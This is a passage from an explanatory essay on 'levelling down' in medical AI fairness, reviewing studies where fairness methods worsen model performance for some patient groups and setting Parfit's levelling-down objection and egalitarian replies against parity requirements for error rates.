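The result conflicts less with Pfohl and colleagues' findings than it seems to. In the unprivileged group, sensitivity and false alarms usually rose together, as they do when a clinic lowers a threshold, and this can happen even if the model gets no better at telling who is ill. Chen and colleagues also treat a positive prediction as a benefit, so they count a higher false-alarm rate as favouring a group. This is reasonable when a positive prediction leads to a loan, but much less so when it leads to a biopsy.

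Chen and colleagues then tried a simple fix, which they called MirrorFairU. It applies MirrorFair, the strongest of the eight methods, only to the unprivileged group and keeps the ordinary model's predictions for everyone else. MirrorFair trains one model on the original data and another on a counterfactual version of it, then combines their predictions. Compared with standard MirrorFair, the unprivileged group's sensitivity was the same in 31 of 32 tasks and higher in the other. The privileged group's sensitivity was higher in 16 tasks, the same in 15 and lower in one. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly in 28 of the 32 tasks.

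So "zero-sum" misdescribes most of their findings. If the unprivileged group keeps its gains after the privileged group's losses are reversed, those losses were not necessary for the gains. Standard MirrorFair resembles the mixed change in the invented clinic, so the privileged group's loss counts as levelling down.

However, MirrorFairU scored worse than MirrorFair on the usual fairness measures, with a significantly larger gap in sensitivity in seven tasks. A developer who chose between them by the size of the gap would often pick the version that levels down. MirrorFairU also raised the overall selection rate by 3.3 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for MirrorFair. If a clinic has no room for that one extra person in every hundred, the other group's gain may depend on the privileged group's loss after all.

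Only one of the five datasets was medical, with 15,830 people, so the counts are weak evidence about medicine. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues, 2026) is a large medical study of tabular data that found levelling down. It used records of 366,825 episodes of outpatient treatment for opioid addiction in the United States to predict who would drop out early, so that clinics could offer those patients reminders, counselling or other support. The models wrongly flagged Black patients 25 to 30 percentage points more often than White patients, depending on the model.

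Wang and colleagues tried three fairness methods, including separate thresholds for each group. For three of their four models, the thresholds cut the racial gap in false alarms to between 0.6 and 3.1 points, often by raising error rates for every group compared. In some cases, both Black and White patients had more false alarms than before, although the gap shrank. For the fourth model, a neural network, the thresholds left a gap of nearly 20 points.

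These were simple models that used 25 facts about each patient, so levelling down can happen without a huge network that memorises images. The best model had an AUROC of only 0.69.

### Other results from 2025 and 2026

Several recent studies report fairness gains with no loss of performance, but most of them judge this by overall performance. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) replaced the final layer of a chest X-ray network with a different kind of classifier and reported smaller gaps by sex, age and race, with the same or better overall performance. *MultiFair* (2025) also reported more equal results between groups without a loss in overall diagnostic performance.

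An unchanged average can hide one group's loss, as the unchanged total did in the invented clinic. In the data used for *MultiFair*, 76.6% of patients were White, 14.9% Black and 8.5% Asian. If performance is measured by plain accuracy, a nine-point gain for Asian patients would cancel out a one-point loss for White patients, leaving the average unchanged. Nothing suggests this happened. But NH-Fair's results for Bias Mimicking and FSCL are stronger evidence that fairness can improve without any group losing accuracy, because they can be checked for each group.

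Other results show no improvement, or a clear loss:

- *Enhancing Multi-Attribute Fairness in Healthcare Predictive Modeling* (2025) tested methods on data about sepsis and substance use disorder. The method that reduced gaps more came at a significant cost to performance, while a rival kept its performance but did little for fairness.
- *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) compared six strategies on 15 chest X-ray findings. They did not differ significantly in how much AUROC varied between subgroups, but one of them ranked last for the worst-served subgroup.
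- Wohlrapp, Bubeck and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness*, studied AI that cleans up noisy X-rays and MRI scans before another model reads them. They adapted two fairness methods to this step, and neither did much.

*FairLLaVA* (2026) is about systems that write reports on chest X-rays. Some general-purpose models had small gaps between groups, but their reports were substantially worse than the best model's. Reweighting the training data or oversampling smaller groups either left some gaps large or noticeably reduced overall quality. The paper's new method narrowed the gaps substantially while keeping quality close to that of the best existing model. *OxEnsemble* (Rystrøm, Fu and Russell, 2025) also reports better trade-offs between fairness and accuracy than earlier methods on three medical imaging datasets.

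The size of the loss depends mostly on the method and how strongly developers apply it. On the skin-lesion images, methods that narrowed the gap by hurting both groups lowered AUROC by about 2 to 5 points. Mild penalties, balanced data and varied training images often cause no loss. Strong penalties for violating equalised odds reduce accuracy at least slightly for nearly every group in nearly every medical dataset where researchers have increased the penalty step by step.

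### What these experiments can't show

All these studies used data that hospitals, insurers or treatment programmes had already collected, and some of the labels are poor. Zhang and colleagues asked a radiologist to check 1,200 reports that an automatic tool had labelled as showing nothing wrong, and the label was right for only 64.1% of them. It was least reliable for patients over 80, the age group for which the models also seemed to perform worst. Part of that gap may come from wrong labels, so a method that closes it could make the model worse for younger patients to match a deficit that is smaller than it appears.

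The studies also measure how accurate predictions are, but whether patients are harmed or helped depends on what doctors do with those predictions. A fall of three points in AUROC might mean many additional missed cancers at the threshold a clinic uses, or none. A radiologist may catch a tumour that the model missed, or may trust the model and miss it too. Pfohl and colleagues concluded that developers should pursue fairness measures only if they can relate them to the effects of the treatment that a prediction triggers, which almost none of these studies do.

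The figures also don't measure how often levelling down happens in practice. Researchers deliberately increase penalties to see what goes wrong, and a hospital might choose much smaller ones. The measures are coarse too. The systematic review *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* found that all its included studies assessed fairness by comparing groups, and warns that this can hide inequalities within them.

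There appears to be no documented case of developers levelling down a medical AI system in clinical use to meet a fairness requirement. The evidence comes from experiments on stored data. The lack of documented cases is only weak reassurance, because outsiders could detect levelling down only if a developer published each group's results before and after the change, along with the alternatives it rejected.

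## What is Parfit's levelling-down objection, and how do egalitarians answer it?

Experiments can measure how much one group loses when a method makes two groups equal, but they can't settle whether that equality has any value. The best-known argument that it may have none comes from the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit. Other philosophers had made similar points, but Parfit (1995) gave the argument its current name, the Levelling Down Objection, in *Equality or Priority?*, the text of a 1991 lecture.

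Parfit uses numbers to represent how well people's lives go. The numbers are rough, but each unit is an equal benefit to whoever receives it, so going from 9 to 10 benefits a person as much as going from 99 to 100. Benefits can include health, education or a longer life as well as happiness. Nobody in the examples deserves more than anyone else or has a prior claim to what they have.

### Two kinds of egalitarian

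Telic egalitarians believe it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others, even when the inequality has no effects at all. The name comes from the Greek word for an end or goal, because on this view equality makes an outcome better. Inequality can also have bad effects, such as envy or the power it gives some people over others, but utilitarians, who care only about the total amount of benefit, can object to those too.

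To test whether someone believes that inequality is bad in itself, Parfit imagines a Divided World in which neither half of humanity knows the other exists, perhaps because nobody has yet crossed the Atlantic. Either half the people have a well-being level of 100 and half have 200, or everyone has 140. The inequality in the first case can't cause envy or domination, so anyone who prefers the second case because it is more equal must hold this belief.

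Deontic egalitarians believe that people should sometimes aim for equality, but always for some other moral reason, usually justice. For example, they object when an official hands out publicly owned goods unequally without a reason, because this treats some people unfairly. When some people are born healthier or more talented than others, nobody has done wrong, so a deontic egalitarian may regret only the effects of this inequality. Many telic egalitarians think the inequality itself is bad, even if nobody can change it.

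### Blinding the sighted

A telic egalitarian can think it bad that some people are sighted and others blind. Parfit considers two ways to end that inequality. In one, a genetic change causes everyone to be born as a twin, with one twin always blind. Surgeons then move one eye from each sighted baby to its sibling, so the sighted twin's loss lets the other twin see. Many people would be horrified by this policy, but Parfit was inclined to think it justified.

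In the other, someone removes the eyes of the sighted and gives them to nobody. Everyone is then equally blind, and the people who were blind before have gained nothing. If inequality is bad in itself, this too must be an improvement in one way. The argument runs as follows:

1. Inequality is bad in itself.
2. If something is bad in itself, its disappearance is in one way a change for the better, however it happens.
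3. Levelling down makes an inequality disappear.
4. So levelling down is in one way a change for the better, even when it is worse for some people and better for nobody.
5. But levelling down is not in any way a change for the better.
6. So inequality is not bad in itself.

The critic has to defend premise 5, which is a strong claim. A telic egalitarian can agree that blinding people would be terribly wrong, so pointing this out doesn't establish the premise. To keep wrongdoing out of the example, Parfit also imagines a natural disaster that destroys the extra resources of the better-off and benefits no one. A telic egalitarian must accept that this disaster is in some way good, however slightly, which the critic must deny.

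Parfit thought the objection had great force but was not decisive, and he repeated this view two decades later in *Another Defence of the Priority View* (2012).

### How different views rank the same outcomes

For people who accept the objection, Parfit offers the priority view, on which benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are. The view therefore usually favours equality, but it gives equality no value of its own. Parfit compares this to altitude. Climbers high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and they would even if nobody were lower down. Likewise, on the priority view, a badly off person's need is no less urgent if nobody else is better off.

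A related view, sufficiency, holds that what matters is whether people have enough. In *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*, Crisp defends a version that gives the worse-off priority only up to the level where their situation no longer calls for compassion.

The table applies these views to one person from each half of the Divided World and adds an outcome in which the better-off person falls to the other's level. The weights and cut-offs are invented, and other choices would change the scores.

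| View | How it scores an outcome | Unequal: 200/100 | Levelled down: 100/100 | Shared: 140/140 | Is levelling down better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality alone | The gap (lower is better) | 100 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Total welfare | The sum | 300 | 200 | 280 | No, worse |
| Priority | The sum, with units above 150 counting half | 275 | 200 | 280 | No, worse |
| Sufficiency, with enough set at 120 | People without enough (lower is better) | 1 | 2 | 0 | No, worse |
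| Sufficiency, with enough set at 80 | People without enough (lower is better) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Neither better nor worse |
| Equality and total welfare together | The sum minus half the gap | 250 | 200 | 280 | Worse overall, but better in one way |

Someone who cared only about equality would be indifferent between everyone living at 100 and everyone living at 140, which is why almost nobody holds that view. Sufficientarians can also be indifferent to levelling down. If two people have enough, taking 100 units from one of them makes the outcome no worse as long as that person still has enough, unless the view also values benefits above that threshold.

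The priority view and the mixed view in the last row both rank sharing above inequality and inequality above levelling down, so a person's choices among these three outcomes cannot reveal which of the two views they hold. The views differ only over whether removing the gap has any value when nobody gains.

### Worse overall, but better in one way

Most telic egalitarians are pluralists, meaning they value other things besides equality. They can say that blinding the sighted would be much worse overall, because the loss of sight far outweighs the gain in equality. This answers the charge that they want to blind people, but it doesn't answer the levelling-down objection, which is that they still count the gain in equality in favour of the change. Some egalitarians reply that a moral theory only has to give believable verdicts overall. Parfit disagrees, because a theory's verdicts can be right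 even if it is wrong about which facts make an outcome better or worse.

Pluralism doesn't guarantee the right overall verdict, either. If the mixed view in the table subtracted one and a half times the gap instead of half of it, the unequal outcome would score 150 and the levelled-down outcome 200, making levelling down better overall. Parfit calls egalitarians who accept this kind of result Strong, and those who hold that levelling down always makes things worse overall Moderate.

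Critics have called the Moderate position trivial because the badness of inequality can't amount to much if it never outweighs a gain to the better-off. Parfit replies that the badness and the gain rise together. When nobody loses, inequality can grow a great deal only if some people gain a great deal. A Moderate can therefore prefer half the people at 100 and half at 200 to everyone at 100, and still think that half at 70 and half at 200 would be worse than everyone at 100, because the worse-off have lost.

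The reply depends on how one measures inequality. In a footnote, Parfit credits the philosopher Shelly Kagan with a possible counterexample in which a very few people become much better off than everyone else. The gain in total welfare is small, but on some measures the inequality is huge. Gustafsson (2020) argues in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality* that on one such measure, which adds up the gaps between every pair of people, the objection leaves inequality with the least possible weight.

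Suppose that ten people have a welfare level of 100 and one has 200. Lowering the eleventh person to 100 removes 100 units of welfare and ten gaps of 100, or 1,000 units of inequality. The levelled-down outcome is worse overall only if a unit of inequality counts for less than a tenth of a unit of welfare. With *n* people, one of whom is better off than the rest, it must count for less than 1/(*n* − 1).

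That limit rules out the judgement Parfit used to show that Moderates are real egalitarians. Moving from everyone at 100 to half at 70 and half at 200 raises average welfare by 35 units. The deduction for gaps is at most 32.5 × *n*/(*n* − 1) per person, which is less than 35 when there are more than 14 people. A Moderate who uses this measure must then prefer the unequal outcome, although each person in the worse-off half loses 30 units.

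Inequality still has some influence. Under the same limit, in a large population, an outcome with everyone at 140 is better than one with half at 100 and half at 200, which averages 150 but scores only about 125 per person. A Moderate could also choose a different measure. The reply still works, but it needs a specific account of how bad each pattern of inequality is.

*Egalitarian nonconsequentialism and the levelling down objection* (2018) argues that adding other values does not adequately answer even the charge that egalitarians must sometimes favour levelling down all things considered.

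### Can an outcome be worse if it is worse for nobody?

Larry Temkin, an American philosopher, accepts that a world in which only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world in which everyone is. He doesn't think anyone should blind the sighted: "Equality is not all that matters. But it matters some." In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, he argues that his view sounds absurd only to people who rely on a principle they rarely examine. The principle, which he calls the Slogan, is that one situation can't be worse or better than another in any respect unless it is worse or better for someone in some respect.

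Temkin's main counterexample compares two afterlives. In the first, saints live well and sinners live badly, as they deserve. In the second, the saints live no worse than before, but the sinners now live better than the saints. The second is worse for nobody, yet most people would think something is wrong with it. If they are right, an outcome can be worse in one respect without being worse for anyone, and the Slogan is false.

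A second counterexample concerns future people. A generation can use up its resources and have children now, or conserve its resources and have children a few years later. The later children would live better, but they would be different people, because they would come from different sperm and eggs. The children born under the wasteful policy would not have existed under the other one, so the waste is not worse for them. The wasteful policy still seems worse. Some philosophers would limit the Slogan to choices that don't affect who is born, which answers this counterexample but not the one about the saints.

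The philosopher John Broome replies that the second afterlife is worse for the saints, because suffering an injustice is bad for you. Temkin answers that the saints may not know how the sinners live, or may be happy for them. And if a world contains only sinners, all living as well as saints would deserve to, it is hard to say who suffers from the injustice. Broome sees no injustice in that world, because he thinks desert only determines how people should fare compared with others. Temkin thinks it does more, since a punishment can be excessive for the crime no matter how anyone else fares.

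Broome holds that injustice is always bad for its victims, though they may not notice. Temkin points out that if Broome is right, an egalitarian could say the same about inequality, and the Slogan would no longer count against equality. Ramsay tries to block this reply by arguing that freedom, rights, autonomy and virtue can all be understood in terms of their effects on people, but equality of outcome can't.

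Parfit also resists the idea that inequality harms people without their knowing it, because it seems false that people in Europe would have been better off if, unknown to them, people across the Atlantic had been poorer.

Temkin's case against the Slogan is strong, but it answers the objection only if the objection depends on the Slogan, which Parfit denies. A person can think it good for wrongdoers to get the punishment they deserve, even if it helps nobody, and still see nothing good in everyone becoming blind. Parfit suggests that when many people who want wealth spread more equally consider such cases, they will find that they cared about the well-being of the worse-off rather than equality.

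Doran (2001), in *Reconsidering the Levelling-down Objection against Egalitarianism*, offers the critic a principle to replace the Slogan. Doran allows that some ideals are valuable without being good for anyone, but rejects equality because its value is not tied to individuals in a particular way. Desert shows why this distinction is attractive. A sinner's punishment is fitting because of something the sinner did, whereas the supposed gain in equality when a sighted person goes blind depends only on someone else already being blind.

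Temkin can ask why that distinction should matter. An unfairness between two people is still about those people, and Temkin regards undeserved inequality as that kind of unfairness. Without an independent reason to exclude comparisons, Doran's principle may persuade only those who already doubt that equality has value.

Temkin's position survives because nobody has shown it to be inconsistent. It requires him to believe that there is something good about everyone being blind. He openly accepts this, and thinks critics who insist that nothing about it could be good are denying his view without arguing against it.

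### Equality that counts only when someone gains

Conditional egalitarians hold that equality is valuable in itself, but only if it benefits at least one person. Levelling down benefits nobody, so on their view the equality it produces has no value. They therefore reject premise 2, that the end of something bad is always an improvement in one way, however it comes about.

Holtug (2007), in *A Note on Conditional Egalitarianism*, argues that the proposal violates transitivity, the rule that if C is better than B and B is better than A, then C is better than A. A pair of steps described by Weber (2014), in *Prioritarianism*, shows how this can happen. With invented numbers, they are:

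| Step | First person | Second person | Gap | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the start | 20 | 10 | 10 | |
| B | 9 | 11 | 2 | The second person, by 1 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 0 | The first person, by 1 |

Each step reduces the gap and benefits someone, so a conditional egalitarian must judge B better than A with respect to equality, and C better than B. By transitivity, C is better than A. But going straight from A to C is levelling down, since the first person falls from 20 to 10 and the second stays at 10. The conditional egalitarian must therefore say that C is not better than A, which contradicts what the two earlier judgements imply.

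Holtug also argues that nothing plausibly explains why the condition should hold. Suppose a conditional egalitarian gives equality great weight. Moving from 200/100 to 100/100 is then a loss, but moving to 101/101 may be a large improvement, because one person's gain of a single unit makes the full value of equality count. It is hard to see how so small a benefit could give equality a value that it otherwise lacks.

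The first argument would fail if comparisons in terms of equality needn't be transitive. A conditional egalitarian could say so, but would then have to explain how to choose when A, B and C are all available. This is the weakest of the replies meant to preserve the idea that equality is valuable in itself.

### Putting welfare inside the principle of equality

Christiano and Braynen (2008), in *Inequality, injustice and levelling down*, argue that a proper principle of equality never favours levelling down. They reject what they call a purely structural conception, on which only the pattern of shares matters. On their common good conception, one finds the ideal by taking the available distribution with the highest average welfare and imagining its total welfare shared equally. The world is more unjust the further it is from that ideal.

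In the table's example, the outcome 200/100 has the highest average, 150, so the ideal is 150/150 even if nobody can bring it about. Universal blindness is not an egalitarian's ideal on this view, because more welfare is available. According to Weber, Christiano reasons that anyone who wants people to have equal amounts of something must also think that more of it is better than less.

The idea needs a careful measure of distance from the ideal. If one adds up how far each person is from 150, the outcomes 200/100 and 100/100 are both 100 units from the ideal. Lowering the first person from 200 to 150 would even halve the distance, although nobody gains. Christiano and Braynen avoid this by requiring that when one state is better for some people and worse for nobody, it must also be less unjust, so a person's surplus above the ideal can't count against an outcome.

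If the measure adds up a separate score for each person, it can meet Christiano and Braynen's requirement only if welfare above 150 counts slightly in an outcome's favour. To favour the worse-off, it must also give more weight to welfare below 150. The priority row of the table works the same way. The main difference is that Christiano and Braynen set the cut-off by how much welfare is available, so one person's claim still depends on how much there is to share.

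They could instead use a measure that includes the gap, like the mixed view in the table. A critic would then ask whether shrinking the gap is good in one way, and they would have to answer that the gap has no value apart from the whole principle. Either way, the reply escapes the objection, but equality as a mere pattern no longer matters, and Temkin thinks that pattern is part of what egalitarians care about. He notes that many people think a society becomes more equal if its top group falls to the level of the group just below it.

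### Equality as a matter of justice

Deontic egalitarians reject premise 1, that inequality is bad in itself, so the argument does not apply to them. Parfit describes two ways they can also avoid levelling down entirely. They can hold that there is a reason to remove an inequality only when, and because, doing so benefits the worse-off. Or they can hold that the worse-off have a claim to be raised to the level of others, but no claim that others be brought down to theirs.

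A deontic view needs one of these additions to avoid the objection, because a rule that only requires giving everyone the same is satisfied when everyone gets nothing. Parfit cites Christopher Ake, who understood justice as complete equality of benefits and burdens. Ake accepted that it would, strictly speaking, be just to burden a person who had come into good fortune until equality returned, but he thought other values would override justice in such a case. Telic pluralists give the same answer, and it leaves the same problem, since there is still some reason to impose the burden.

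Even in its safe form, the deontic view requires its holders to give up some beliefs. In the Divided World, they can't say that half the people at 100 and half at 200 is a worse outcome than everyone at 140, because neither half has wronged the other. They may also have less to say about luck. Parfit imagines people about to share some resources equally when a gust of wind scatters the resources unevenly. If the only reason to share equally was to avoid favouritism, there is no reason to gather them up and start again, because nobody has favoured anyone, though many egalitarians would want to do so.

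### Does the priority view have the same problem?

Some philosophers argue that the priority view is no less vulnerable to the objection than telic egalitarianism. Persson (2008), in *Why Levelling Down could be Worse for Prioritarianism than for Egalitarianism*, considers the average moral value of benefits. On the priority view, the benefits that make some people better off than others have the least moral value, so removing them raises the average. In the table, levelling down raises it from 0.92 per unit of welfare (a score of 275 for 300 units) to 1 (200 for 200 units).

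The arithmetic is right, but it does little damage to prioritarianism. Weber replies that prioritarians value the total, not the average, and the total falls from 275 to 200. A higher average is no more a problem for them than a higher share of people who like scrambled eggs would be, since they value neither.

*Giving Up Levelling Down* (Brown, 2003) argues that prioritarians must also accept that levelling down is better in one respect. Roughly, as Weber summarises Brown's proposal, one outcome is better than another in some respect if it would be better overall when they differed in no other relevant respect. The outcomes 150/150 and 200/100 both contain 300 units, but on the priority view they score 300 and 275, and they differ only in that the first is equal. By Brown's test, prioritarians must therefore agree that equality makes an outcome better in one respect. Since 100/100 is more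 equal than 200/100, they must also agree that levelling down is better in that respect.

Weber answers that equality has no value of its own on the priority view, so the levelled-down outcome isn't better in any way that prioritarians care about. They would explain the difference between 150/150 and 200/100 by who gets the benefits, since the second person's extra 50 units count for more than the first person's. Anyone who accepts that explanation will think the respect Brown's test finds explains nothing. Those who think a respect is whatever makes the difference in such comparisons will side with Brown, and will then have to drop the levelling-down objection or find another test.

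Temkin develops a charge from Persson's work against people who adopt the priority view because they believe that an outcome's value depends only on how much it benefits people. The charge isn't that the priority view levels down, but that prioritarians themselves reject this belief. They think that benefiting a worse-off person makes the outcome better than giving an equal benefit to a better-off person, so they already accept a source of value that benefits alone don't explain. This is a good argument against using the Slogan as a reason to choose priority over equality, but it doesn't affect Parfit's own case, since Parfit never relied on the Slogan.

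The priority view does level down if stated carelessly. Weber shows that if the view weights a person's entire gain or loss according to the level where that person started, each step in a series can count as an improvement even though the series ends in a levelled-down outcome. To avoid this, the weight has to fall unit by unit as a person's welfare rises, as it does at 150 in the table.

The priority view avoids the objection but has awkward implications about risk. Parfit imagines two strangers, Tom and Ted, who are equally likely to be both very badly off, at 10, or both very well off, at 80. Someone who doesn't know which must choose between an act that raises them both to 20 if they are badly off and one that raises them both to 91 if they are well off. The first act gives each man an expected benefit of 5 units, and the second gives 5.5. Prioritarians recommend the first, although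 the second offers each man a better prospect and there is no inequality between the men.

Parfit accepted this because the smaller benefit would come when they needed it more. He added that egalitarians should agree if Tom and Ted might be worse off than most other people, so the case may not separate the two views in practice. But a critic who thinks a stranger should simply give each of them the better prospect can object that the priority view, too, can lead to a choice that is worse for everyone it affects, at least in expectation.

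## Does the objection apply to equal performance between groups of patients?

Parfit's argument concerns how well people's lives go, whereas a parity requirement equalises a model's error rates between groups. Health economists had already extended Parfit's concern from welfare to health. *The ideal of equal health revisited* (Norheim and Asada, 2009) quotes a widely cited article by Culyer and Wagstaff, who define a fair distribution of health care as one that produces equal health. Culyer and Wagstaff add that the definition will almost certainly need a side condition to rule out pursuing equality by deliberately making some people less healthy. The philosopher Norman Daniels calls the goal "levelling up", meaning bringing everyone in poor health up to the level of the healthy.

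Norheim and Asada build the side condition into their own principle. They propose that every person or group should have equal health unless equality is possible only by making someone less healthy or medicine can't yet improve health any further. Taken literally, the invented clinic could refuse the linked trade as well as pure levelling down under this principle. When the clinic has no spare scan appointments, it can match the two groups' results only by taking appointments from group A, so the principle does not count the gap as unfair.

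Few people in health policy defended achieving equality by deliberately harming patients. But a model's sensitivity is less directly tied to a patient's welfare than health is, so the same conclusion doesn't automatically apply to equal model performance.

### A correct flag is not yet a benefit

A patient with cancer benefits from a correct flag only if treatment follows. Suppose that in the invented clinic 95% of correctly flagged patients in group B start treatment in time, but only 70% of those in group A do, because many of them live far from a hospital. The model finds 90 cancers in A and 80 in B, so 63 patients in A and 76 in B get timely treatment. If the clinic lowers A's sensitivity to 80%, only 56 patients in A are treated in time. This closes the gap in sensitivity but widens the gap in timely treatment from 13 patients to 20.

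Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that the statistical properties of algorithms have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) objects that standard parity criteria rely on a very narrow idea of what is good for someone, because they measure only decisions or only outcomes.

*AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) presents an economic model in which an equal-accuracy rule can harm the disadvantaged patients it is meant to protect, even though the two groups differ only in how much it costs to improve the algorithm for them. The doctors in the model care about their patients but also want the payment that comes with using AI, and a single accuracy standard distorts their choices about when to use it. The result is theoretical and depends on doctors having that financial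 incentive.

A defender of parity could reply that lower accuracy need not make patients worse off, but this weakens the case for parity at least as much as it weakens the objection. If a radiologist reads every scan anyway and catches the tumours that the model misses, lowering group A's sensitivity does those patients little harm. But then group B's lower sensitivity also did little harm, and there was hardly any inequality in welfare to remove. If radiologists catch the missed tumours in A but not in B, levelling down is harmless, but it leaves B's patients as exposed as before.

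### Groups and the people in them

Making group averages equal can increase inequality between individuals. Suppose half the people in group A have a welfare of 50 and half have 90, while half of group B have 50 and half have 70. The averages are 70 and 60. If a policy takes 20 units from each person in the worse-off half of A, both groups average 60, but the gap between the best-off and worst-off people grows from 40 units to 60. Egalitarians who care about inequality between individuals, as Temkin does, would say that the policy had made inequality worse.

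A model's poor performance for one group also does not show that the group is disadvantaged in general. *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare* gives the example of a breast-cancer algorithm that could help tens of thousands of women but cannot yet help the small number of men with the disease. Those men include both advantaged and disadvantaged people.

The philosopher Sune Holm has tried to ground parity of performance in John Broome's theory of fairness, which holds that people's claims to a good should be met in proportion to their strength. In *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, Castro and Loi reply that the theory requires equal chances for individuals, such as an equal chance of an accurate prediction, and that group parity does not provide them. For example, a model might have 80% sensitivity for tumours in two groups. In the first, every patient with a tumour might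 have an 80% chance of being flagged. In the second, the model might always detect the tumours of four-fifths of these patients and never detect those of the rest. The groups pass a test of equal opportunity, but some patients in the second have no chance of being flagged.

### Parity as a sign of unfair treatment

Someone can want equal error rates without thinking they are good in themselves. A gap may be evidence of earlier unfairness, such as training data that included too few patients from one group. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) treats group parity as a check for structural injustice, not as a theory of justice. Mittelstadt and colleagues also accept that a gap can be a useful warning.

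If that is why parity matters, there is no reason to level down. Degrading the model for group A closes the gap that would have alerted the next auditor to the shortage of data on group B, but the shortage remains. Levelling down becomes a risk again when developers enforce parity as a constraint instead of using it as a check. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* warns that enforcing such a criterion could lower the share of people in every group who have enough, or make the worst-off individuals even worse off.

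Holm has also defended a reading on which parity is a requirement and not just a symptom. Holm treats algorithmic fairness as a question about how to distribute classifications among groups, and interprets the demand for parity as deontic egalitarianism, so defenders of parity don't have to believe that equal error rates make the world better. Holm argues that this lets them answer the complaint that they would choose a model that is worse for some groups and better for none.

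The answer succeeds against Parfit's original argument, which concerns whether levelling down makes an outcome better in any way. But a hospital has to decide whether it has any reason to make its model worse for group A. If the deontic requirement is simply to treat the groups the same, the hospital does have such a reason, and a version of the objection still applies.

A defender of parity can avoid the objection by adding one of the limits Parfit described, so that the worse-served group has a claim only to better performance for itself. That limit is natural for patients, but it changes what parity means. If the clinic must improve performance for group B only when it can, it is no longer required to equalize error rates.

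The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* entry distinguishes comparative complaints from non-comparative ones. A patient in group B can make the non-comparative complaint that the model misses too many cancers like theirs, or the comparative complaint that it misses more of theirs than of group A's. Levelling down addresses only the comparative complaint, because it makes the model less accurate for group A without helping it find more cancers in group B.

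### Thomsen's cancer cases

Thomsen, in *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*, asks why it is bad when an algorithm that ignores group membership still disadvantages a minority. Thomsen's answer is harm, and much of the argument shows that a failure of parity can't be the explanation. The examples involve a hospital whose model decides whether tumours are malignant. Untreated malignant tumours are fatal, but treatment has very bad side effects, so either kind of mistake hurts the patient.

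In one example, disease rates differ between groups, so even a perfect model fails demographic parity, and the hospital could achieve it only by misdiagnosing people. In another, the model is 99% accurate for majority patients and 95% accurate for minority patients, and nobody can raise the lower figure. Making accuracy equal would then mean misdiagnosing four more majority patients in every hundred. Thomsen calls this "wholly awful" and denies that it would be an improvement in any respect.

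In a subtler example, untreated malignant tumours kill majority patients but not minority patients, who would still be better off with treatment. The model is equally accurate for both groups, but it makes more false alarms among majority patients and misses more tumours among minority patients. The hospital could give both groups the same mix of errors by swapping some of the majority's false alarms for missed tumours. Accuracy would stay the same in both groups, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would not notice that more majority patients were dying and no minority patient had benefited.

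Thomsen's objection, unlike Parfit's, is about reasons for acting, so it also applies to a deontic defence of parity that sets no limit on levelling down. Thomsen acknowledges that egalitarians such as Temkin see something good in a levelled-down outcome, but doubts that this helps parity. Egalitarians care about how good people's whole lives are, which error rates often reflect poorly. Parity also favours closing a gap whether the patients who lose are privileged or already badly off, a difference that would matter a great deal to an egalitarian.

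This reply does not settle one common case. When the worse-served patients are also worse off over their whole lives, missing more cancers among the other patients makes lives more equal. Temkin would see some good in that, and Thomsen can then only appeal to the judgement that there is none, which Parfit's critics dispute.

Thomsen's own account depends on what the developers could have done:

- If they could have improved the model for minority patients at no cost to anyone, the gap harms those patients.
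- If nobody could have improved it, the patients are badly off, but the unequal treatment has not harmed them.
- If they could have improved it only at the majority's expense, it matters who suffers more from a wrong diagnosis. Minority patients often do, partly because of past discrimination.

The last case covers the linked trade, so Thomsen's account can support it. The account doesn't support pure levelling down unless the unequal treatment itself causes harm, for instance by making minority patients feel neglected.

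### When the model works better for disadvantaged patients

Parity treats a gap in performance the same way whichever group it favours, and the results are strangest when a model serves a disadvantaged group best. Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, call such models "affirmative algorithms". Their example is knee arthritis, which doctors grade from X-rays on a scale that researchers developed in the 1960s with white British patients. The grades explain only a small part of the extra pain that Black patients in the United States report. Pierson and colleagues trained a network to predict patients' reported pain from a more diverse set of X-rays, and its predictions explained much more of the extra pain.

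Pierson and colleagues acknowledged that their algorithm might be biased against white patients. Nobody has shown that it is, but Grote and Keeling assume so for the sake of argument. They suppose that a doctor is right about 70% of Black patients and 90% of white patients, while the algorithm is right about 90% of Black patients and 70% of white patients. The middle column of the table gives their figures. The last column applies the same assumptions to an algorithm that developers have levelled down to 70% for everyone.

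| Who makes the diagnosis | Original algorithm, Black/white | Levelled-down algorithm, Black/white |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 70/90 | 70/90 |
| Algorithm alone | 90/70 | 70/70 |
| Average of the two judgements | 80/80 | 70/80 |
| Whichever is more confident | 90/90 | 70/90 |

When doctors use the original algorithm, each can correct the other's errors, and results can be equal across groups. The levelled-down algorithm satisfies parity, but the final diagnoses are again worse for Black patients. Grote and Keeling conclude that fairness should be judged by the final decision, not the algorithm's output.

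The arithmetic is idealised, because averaging two judgements does not generally average their accuracy, and letting the more confident one decide works only if both are more confident when they are more likely to be right. Inexperienced clinicians also tend to rely too heavily on algorithms. Grote and Keeling reject the simplest way to get 90/90, sending Black patients to the algorithm and white patients to a doctor, because patients might find it degrading. The case still shows that applying a fairness rule to the algorithm alone can worsen care for the people such rules usually aim to protect.

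### One retinopathy tool under seven theories of justice

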